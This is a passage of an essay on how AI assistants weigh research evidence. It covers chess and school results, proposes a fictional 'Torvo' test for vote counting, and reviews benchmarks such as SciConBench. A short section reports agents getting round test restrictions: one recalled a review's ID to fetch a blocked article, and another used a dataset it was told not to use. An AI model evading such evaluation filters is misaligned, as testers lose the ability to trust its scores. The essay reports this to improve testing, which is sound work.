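| Pooled estimate | Across 24 studies, children who had chess lessons scored 0.38 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.25 higher in reading. |
| Estimate corrected for missing results | The gain in mathematics is probably well below 0.38, because published studies of school results show signs of publication bias. An exact figure would depend on the method of correction. |
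| Verdict graded by quality | Chess lessons probably make little or no difference to test scores a year later. It is very uncertain whether they help straight after a course. |
| Existing reviews and experts | A 2016 meta-analysis found a moderate benefit but criticised the studies behind it. A 2022 review had serious doubts about the benefit for school results. |

The pooled estimate could mislead a parent more than the count, because 0.38 looks like a measurement of what chess does, while the count at least looks undecided. Adding the English trial would help, since it had more than three-quarters as many pupils as the 24 earlier studies combined. If we take its effect as zero and weight by the number of pupils, the average across all subjects and abilities falls from 0.34 to about 0.19. But that figure would combine tests taken straight after the lessons with tests taken a year later,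 and it would still include the placebo effect.

The graded verdict is the most useful of the five because it separates lasting effects from short-term ones. The rating of "probably" is a judgement. Randomised trials start at high certainty, and taking off one level seems fair because the English test was easy and the Bangladeshi trial's result went in the opposite direction. A stricter reviewer might take off two levels and write "may". For short-term gains, weak designs, conflicting results and publication bias all lower the certainty of the evidence.

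The existing reviews support this verdict but are older or less specific. Nobody seems to have surveyed researchers about chess, so an assistant should not claim that experts agree, even though The Conversation's *Does playing chess make you smarter* calls hopes of better school results "wishful thinking".

### A short answer for a parent

An assistant could combine the best parts of these answers as follows.

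> Chess lessons probably don't improve children's school results by much, at least in the long run. In the largest trial, in 100 English schools, pupils who had chess lessons did no better in mathematics, reading or science a year later. The certainty is moderate, because the mathematics test was easy and a smaller trial in Bangladesh found better grades. Other studies found that mathematics scores were higher soon after a course, by about 6 points on a test where most children score between 85 and 115. It is very uncertain how much of this was due to chess, because few of these studies compared it with another new activity. Studies that found no benefit may also be missing. This answer is based on two reviews and six individual studies from a search for trials and reviews, not on a full systematic search. A large trial that compared chess with another game and tested children straight after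 the lessons could change this answer.

The answer gives the estimate in points because few parents know what 0.38 standard deviations means. It gives a reason for each rating, so someone who thinks the English test was a good one can disagree with the "moderate" rating. Its last sentence helps readers judge news about chess. Another small study without a proper comparison group should not change their minds, even if it claims "strong evidence" of benefits, as *Research on the application of chess teaching in the intellectual development* does.

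The answer should describe the search, because a reader who knows only that the meter counted 17 papers might assume there were no others to find. Gardiner (2025), in *Learning, Practising and Competing in Chess*, reviewed 393 studies, though most of them probably don't test whether chess lessons raise school results.

### Length and false doubt

The first sentence of the sample answer is much closer to the truth than the meter's bar and takes about as long to read, roughly two seconds. Reading time matters because, as defenders of the meter can fairly point out, a careful answer nobody finishes is no better than a crude one. Most people won't read three paragraphs, so an assistant can show the first and let readers open the rest, as long as the first sentence includes the level of certainty. An assistant that opened with "Chess improves mathematics scores by 6 points" and put the doubts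 in the second paragraph would mislead most of its users.

A more serious objection is that hedging can create doubt about settled questions, as the tobacco industry did on purpose. Budescu's results suggest that even careful scientists can create such doubt by accident, since readers take "very likely" to mean something much less certain than the scientists intended. If an assistant attached a list of limitations to every answer, people might conclude that the cause of global warming is as uncertain as the benefits of chess.

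An answer should leave out the hedge when the evidence doesn't call for one. GRADE's wording for high certainty is a plain statement. The IPCC said in 2013 that it was "extremely likely" that humans had caused most of the warming since 1950, but by 2021 it had dropped the qualifier and called human influence on the warming "unequivocal".

Parts of a settled question can still be uncertain. The same 2021 report estimates that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by about 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. An assistant asked about climate change should state without qualification that humans are causing it, and give the range only for how much warming to expect.

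## How to test an assistant for vote counting

An assistant could give a well-worded answer about chess and still have reached it by counting papers. To check, a tester can invent a set of studies in which the vote count and the combined evidence support opposite conclusions, then see which conclusion the assistant reaches. Nobody seems to have tested a language model this way, so the design below is a proposal, although researchers have already tried several parts of it.

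### Inventing studies with a known answer

The subject should be fictional, because models have read a lot about real games such as chess and may answer from memory. Suppose a new board game, Torvo, either raises children's mathematics scores by 3 points or does nothing, and both possibilities are equally likely. The scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, so a 3-point gain is 0.2 standard deviations. The tester explains all this to the assistant, gives it a short report of every trial, and asks for the probability that Torvo works.

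Allowing only two possibilities makes the right answer exact. Each trial multiplies the odds that Torvo works by its Bayes factor, whose natural logarithm is:

log Bayes factor = (0.2 × *d* − 0.02) / variance

Here *d* is the trial's effect size, and the variance is about 2 divided by the number of children per group. The pooled evidence is the sum of these logarithms across independent trials.

Suppose a trial with 50 children per group finds a gain of 2.55 points (*d* = 0.17). The p-value is about 0.40, so a vote counter would record the trial as a "no". But the log Bayes factor is 0.35, which raises the odds that Torvo works by about 40%. Any gain above 1.5 points, halfway between the two possibilities, is evidence for Torvo.

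### The splitting test

In one version of the test, the assistant reads about a single trial with 500 children per group, in which the Torvo group scored 3 points higher. The standard error is 0.063 standard deviations, so the difference is 3.2 standard errors from zero and clearly significant. The log Bayes factor is 5, which gives odds of 148 to 1, or a probability of 99.3%.

In the other version, the same 1,000 children are split among ten independent trials with 50 per group. The gains in points are −1.8, −0.3, 0.9, 1.65, 2.55, 3.3, 4.2, 5.1, 6.3 and 8.1. They average 3 points, the standard error of the pooled estimate is still 0.063, and the right answer is still 99.3%. A trial of this size has only about a 17% chance of a significant result, so we expect about two in ten to be significant. In this set, only the two largest gains are.

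Someone who counts significant results would accept Torvo in the first version and reject it in the second. Even someone who counts only the direction of results would be less confident in the second version, since an eight-to-two split gives a sign-test p-value of 0.11. A sound assistant should give nearly the same answer to both versions.

A careful reader might trust ten small trials less than one large one, because small trials are often worse run and others like them may be missing. The tester should therefore state that all ten trials followed the same protocol and that no others exist. If the answer still falls from 99% to 60%, the assistant is probably reacting to the number of non-significant results.

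The amount of text could also affect the answer. When Liu and colleagues split the same words into more records, the models gave them more weight. To rule this out, the tester can present the ten results a third time, as ten schools within one large trial. The three versions contain the same evidence, and the last two have almost the same wording.

An assistant that always concludes that Torvo works would pass the splitting test, so some sets of studies should have a vote count that misleadingly favours Torvo. Suppose six trials with 25 children per group find an average gain of 2.25 points, and one with 400 per group finds a loss of 0.15 points. Six of the seven trials favour Torvo, but the probability that it works is only 2.5%.

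A tester can generate many such sets with a spreadsheet that randomly sets whether Torvo works, then draws trial sizes and results to match. The tester keeps the sets in which the count and the evidence support different conclusions. The exact probabilities are still correct after this selection, because each depends only on the results the assistant sees.

### Changing one thing at a time

The tester can also build paired tests from the ten small trials by changing one feature, asking again in a new conversation, and comparing the two answers.

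| Change to the ten trials | Significant results | Pooled gain | Probability that Torvo works |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 10 | 3.0 points | 99.3% |
| Add a second article about one of the significant trials | 3 of 11 articles | 3.0 points | 99.3% |
| Give the trial that found −0.3 points 800 children per group | 2 of 10 | 1.0 point | 1.8% |
| Reveal ten unpublished trials with an average gain of zero, none significant | 2 of 20 | 1.5 points | 50% |
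| Reveal that both significant trials are fabricated | 0 of 8 | 2.0 points | 77% |
| Ask whether Torvo fails to raise scores | 2 of 10 | 3.0 points | 99.3% |

Enlarging the null trial is the most revealing change. It alters only one number in one report and leaves the count at two in ten, but the probability should fall from 99.3% to 1.8%. An assistant that ignores sample size will hardly change its answer.

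The duplicate article tests for the opposite fault, because it raises the count without adding evidence. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) examines this problem in medical claim checking. As its title implies, a model can recognise that two articles describe one trial and still give the trial too much credit. To see whether a simple instruction helps, testers could borrow the study's prompt for grouping reports by trial before judging the claim.

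Such instructions may only reduce the problem. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), telling models to consider the credibility of their sources weakened the influence of repetition, but in several model families it did not restore the models' ranking of the sources from before any repetition.

The unpublished trials lower both the count and the pooled evidence, so this pair cannot distinguish vote counting from pooling. It does show whether the assistant uses registry records at all. A harder version lists the ten trials as completed but gives no results. The assistant should then become less confident, but how much less depends on why the results are missing.

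Published papers may also have made models too optimistic. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes a test for this, which its authors had not yet run. Researchers would give models the starting details of 200 to 500 completed trials from ClinicalTrials.gov, ask them to estimate each trial's chance of success, and compare the estimates with the outcomes.

Excluding the fabricated trials can mislead a vote counter, because no significant results remain even though the other eight trials still favour Torvo by an average of almost 2 points. The assistant should become less confident without concluding that the game is useless. Milder flaws, such as poor blinding, have no exact correct answer, so the tester can check only whether the probability moves in the right direction. Adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length, for example about the colour of the game board, shows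 how much the answer changes for no reason.

The tester should not point to the flaw or ask about it. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), six models criticised every impossible statistic when they reviewed a claim by itself. When the same kind of claim appeared among other sources, the models treated precise numbers as a sign of credibility even if the numbers made no sense. Telling the models to verify claims did not eliminate this difference. A model that passes an exam on research methods may therefore still rely on a bad trial when a parent asks whether Torvo works.

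*This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a large-scale version of the wording test. The researchers gave eight models the trial abstracts behind Cochrane reviews and asked 6,614 pairs of questions, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" Another model judged the direction of each answer. The two answers agreed in 72.0% of pairs.

Every paired test needs a baseline from several runs of the unchanged version. When the researchers asked the same positive question twice, the answers agreed only 76.2% of the time, so most of the disagreement between the original and reversed wordings was ordinary variation between runs. Reversing the wording added about four percentage points of disagreement. The effect was larger in long conversations in which the user kept pushing one view.

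### Separating votes from evidence

With enough sets of studies, a regression can estimate how strongly the assistant responds to the count and to the evidence. The tester converts each stated probability *p* to log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and fits this equation:

log-odds = *a* + *b* × vote margin + *c* × pooled evidence

The vote margin is the number of significant results in favour of Torvo minus the number of other results. It is +1 for the single large trial and −6 for the ten small ones. The pooled evidence is the sum of the log Bayes factors, which is 5 in both cases. If the null trial has 800 children per group, the margin is still −6 but the pooled evidence falls to −4.

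Suppose an assistant answers 90% for the single trial, 60% for the ten small trials and 40% after the enlargement. The equation gives *b* = 0.26 and *c* = 0.09. Each extra vote multiplies the assistant's odds by about 1.3, while each unit of evidence multiplies them by only 1.09 when it should multiply them by 2.7, so this assistant mostly counts votes. A perfect assistant would answer 99.3%, 99.3% and 1.8%, which gives *a* = 0, *b* = 0 and *c* = 1.

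| *b* (votes) | *c* (evidence) | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Weighs the evidence correctly |
| 0 | Between 0 and 1 | Follows the evidence too cautiously |
| 0 | Above 1 | Overreacts to the evidence |
| Above 0 | Near 0 | Counts votes |
| Above 0 | Clearly above 0 | Mixes the two |

Three sets are enough to solve the equation but too few to make the result reliable. A proper test might use 100 sets and ask about each one five times. The tester should treat repeated answers about one set as a group, since they are not independent. Answers of 0% and 100% have infinite log-odds, so the tester must also choose limits in advance, such as 0.1% and 99.9%.

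The vote count and the strength of the evidence also have to vary separately across the sets. In most real literatures the two rise together, which makes it hard to tell from the regression which one the assistant followed. If their correlation is 0.9, the standard errors of *b* and *c* are 2.3 times as large as with no correlation. Including some sets where the count overstates the evidence and others where it understates it keeps the correlation low. Repeating the analysis with directions of effect or authors' conclusions as the votes can also catch an assistant that ignores significance but still counts the abstracts that call Torvo promising.

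A similar test on people shows why both variables are necessary. In *How do psychology researchers interpret the results of multiple replication studies?*, van den Akker, Wicherts and colleagues (2023) showed psychologists made-up sets of four experiments with between zero and four significant results. In their second study, they told 1,334 researchers that each experiment had 50% power and that the theory had started with a 50% chance of being true. When two of the four results were significant, the researchers put the theory's chance of being true at 47% on average. The correct answer is 97%, because two false positives in four experiments would be very unlikely.

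The researchers' log-odds rose by about 0.7 with each significant result, when they should have risen by about 2.9. The correct calculation best fitted the answers of only about 2% of participants. Many seemed to report the share of significant results, or to average that share with the starting 50%. But all four experiments had equal power, so the count of significant results contained all the available evidence, and even a perfect reasoner's answers would have depended on it. Only sets with studies of different sizes can show whether someone is counting significant results or weighing the evidence.

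A tool that reads only abstracts can also repeat their errors. This paper's original abstract stated that researchers overestimate the evidence in such cases. *Correction* (van den Akker, Wicherts and colleagues, 2025) changed the word to "underestimate". In the two years before that, an assistant could have read the abstract correctly and still reported the opposite of what the paper found.

### Scoring the probabilities

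The regression can explain an assistant's errors but does not show how much they matter. An assistant that always answered 50% would have a vote coefficient of zero and still be useless. A strictly proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score that Igoe and colleagues used for biology, would also penalise that assistant.

Invented studies make such scores more precise. If the right probability is *q* and the assistant answers *p*, its expected Brier score is:

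*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term is due to chance, which no forecaster can avoid. The tester knows *q*, so the assistant's own error is (*p* − *q*)². For the ten small trials, this error is 0.009 for an answer of 90%, 0.154 for 60% and 0.243 for 50%. With real questions, *q* is unknown and the tester can score answers only against what turned out to be true, which takes many more questions.

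The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the true outcome. It penalizes false certainty much more severely than the Brier score does. A forecaster who gives 0.1% to something that turns out to be true scores 6.9, while the worst possible Brier score is 1. The logarithmic score suits medical questions, where a confident mistake can do more harm than several hesitant answers.

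### SciConBench and the clean room

Real questions are harder to design, because someone has to supply the right answers. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* describes SciConBench, which turns the stated objective of each of more than 9,000 Cochrane reviews into a question and uses the reviewers' conclusion as the reference answer. Two medical students checked 100 of the questions and found that 92% were faithful to the review.

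The agent searches the web and writes a paragraph. A language model then breaks the paragraph and the reference answer into atomic facts, statements that each contain a single piece of information. "Torvo probably improves mathematics scores but may not improve reading" would become two facts. Another model labels each of the agent's facts as supported by the review, contradicted by it, or neither.

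Factual precision is the share of the agent's facts that the review supports, multiplied by one minus the share that it contradicts. Factual recall is the share of the reviewers' facts that appear in the agent's answer. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two. If an agent states ten facts, and the review supports five and contradicts one, the agent's precision is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If its answer includes four of the reviewers' ten facts, its recall is 0.40 and its F1 is 0.42.

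An agent that finds the review can copy its conclusion. So the researchers also tested agents in a "clean room", where a filter removes Cochrane's pages, anything with the review's title, and search results newer than the review. They used 268 reviews published after the main models' training data ended.

| System | F1 when it can find the review | F1 in the clean room |
|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | 0.508 | 0.337 |
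| o4-mini-deep-research | 0.427 | 0.315 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 0.392 | 0.220 |

The best clean-room score was 0.337. GPT-5.1 scored slightly higher from memory, without search (0.332), than with search in the clean room. In September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol reached 0.411 on a newer set of 185 reviews, while six other recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, scored between 0.299 and 0.324.

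In the clean room, the review supported 45% of o3-deep-research's facts and contradicted 6%. It neither supported nor contradicted the other 49%, some of which may have been true, so an F1 of 0.337 does not mean that two-thirds of an answer is wrong. The reviewers' own conclusions scored 0.95 when the researchers submitted them as answers, but no independent expert has tried the task, so nobody knows what a good human score would be. The contradictions are more worrying, because at least one appeared in 73% of o3-deep-research's clean-room answers and in 51% of answers from OpenEvidence, a product for doctors that could see the reviews.

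SciConBench was not designed to detect vote counting, and a low score can have many causes. Of 20 agent logs read closely, 18 had errors in combining the evidence, such as overstated certainty or invented effect sizes, and six had errors in finding or choosing sources.

One published error looks like vote counting. When asked about surgery for bleeding in the brain, o3-deep-research answered that large trials had found no statistically significant improvement in survival or recovery. The Cochrane reviewers had concluded that surgery may reduce deaths and improve recovery. o3-deep-research may have treated non-significant results as evidence of no effect, but we can't be sure from one answer.

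A tester could use such cases to build a real-world version of the splitting test. One group of questions would come from reviews in which most trials were non-significant but the pooled effect was clear, and another from reviews in which the trials and the pooled result agreed. The groups should have similar numbers of trials and similar certainty ratings. Otherwise, a gap in accuracy could arise because one group's questions were harder, as it could have in the test by Polzak and colleagues.

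### Choosing the right answers

A new Cochrane review is the most practical reference for medical questions, but a match shows only that the assistant agrees with the reviewers. If all the published trials exaggerate an effect, the review and the assistant can make the same mistake. *MetaSyn* (Xie and Zhang, 2026) provides more variety, with 422 published meta-analyses, the studies each one included, and plausible studies that did not qualify. A tester can use it to check whether an assistant chose the wrong studies or combined the right ones badly.

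Large replications come closer to the truth, because researchers plan them in advance and report them whatever they find. A single ordinary replication is often too weak to show whether an effect exists. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Reproducibility Project* (Etz and Vandekerckhove, 2016) reanalysed 72 psychology findings and the attempts to repeat them. For 64% of the findings, neither the original study nor the replication gave strong evidence for or against the effect. None of the 72 replications gave strong evidence that an effect was absent. Replications across many laboratories are more precise, but few exist.

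The best reference answer may come from a large trial that has not yet reported. The tester asks the assistant to forecast the result, saves the forecast and waits for the trial to report. No model can have seen the answer, but the wait may last years, and each trial gives only one data point.

### Leaks and unreliable judges

Even when a review is recent, a model may have already seen its trials or an earlier version of it. In *EvidenceAgentBench*, all four agents scored 0.03 to 0.15 higher when an earlier version had reached the same conclusion than when there was no earlier version. Testers should report results separately for reviews whose conclusions have changed.

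Agents can also get around a filter. During the SciConBench tests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro recalled a review's identification number and used it to fetch the article from another database. The researchers then blocked this method. Instructions alone are even less reliable. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) told NotebookLM not to use the public dataset that contained the answers, but it still used the dataset when they asked it to search for papers. A tester should therefore save the full log of every search and read some of the logs.

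Long written answers also need a judge, which is usually another model. In SciConBench, two doctors gave the same label to only 69% of the agents' facts, and the model judge agreed with each doctor about as often. Judges can differ much more on vague criteria. In part of *EvidenceAgentBench*, one judge penalised 43% of answers for citing an irrelevant source and another penalised 1%, which was enough to change the ranking of the agents. The tests with Torvo avoid this problem because the answer is a number.

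### From invented studies to real searches

A strong model may recognise the Torvo test as a statistics exercise. Ten neat trials and a request for a probability strongly suggest a meta-analysis, and the leading models Shao and colleagues tested were almost perfect at this kind of arithmetic. The same model might still count papers when a parent asks a casual question.

The tester can check this by using the same studies in two prompts. One presents them as an exercise. The other presents them as ordinary-looking abstracts with uneven sample sizes and some irrelevant detail, followed by a parent's question about whether to buy the game. The assistant first answers in its own words, then gives a probability. If *b* is near zero in the exercise but well above zero in the parent's version, the assistant can weigh evidence but does not do so unprompted.

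Neither version tests the assistant's search. Al Kalbani and colleagues used a known collection of 102 articles that mention the Spanish plume, a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. One coding agent found 42 of the articles on the open web and 82 after logging in to a university library, and another went from 15 to 79. Three tools then had to pick out, from all 102 articles, those in which the plume was important. They wrongly picked between 40% and 79% of the 84 articles that only mentioned it in passing. An assistant with this fault could weigh its studies correctly and still base its answer on papers that barely address the question.

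An assistant that follows the vote count in the invented test, where it has every sample size, effect and standard error, will probably do no better with abstracts that leave them out. One that passes may still struggle with real papers, so the tester should move towards them in steps, from tables of results to invented abstracts, then to real trial reports and finally to a live search. If a vote coefficient first appears with the abstracts, the assistant probably has trouble extracting the numbers rather than combining them.

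Users cannot add invented trials to products such as Consensus, which search their own index, but they can ask real questions on which the vote count is known to conflict with the evidence. For example, a question about vilazodone shows whether the tool mentions the five unpublished trials in which the drug failed or reports only the two successes. Asking each question several times, in both positive and negative wording, takes a few minutes and shows how much the answer depends on chance or phrasing.
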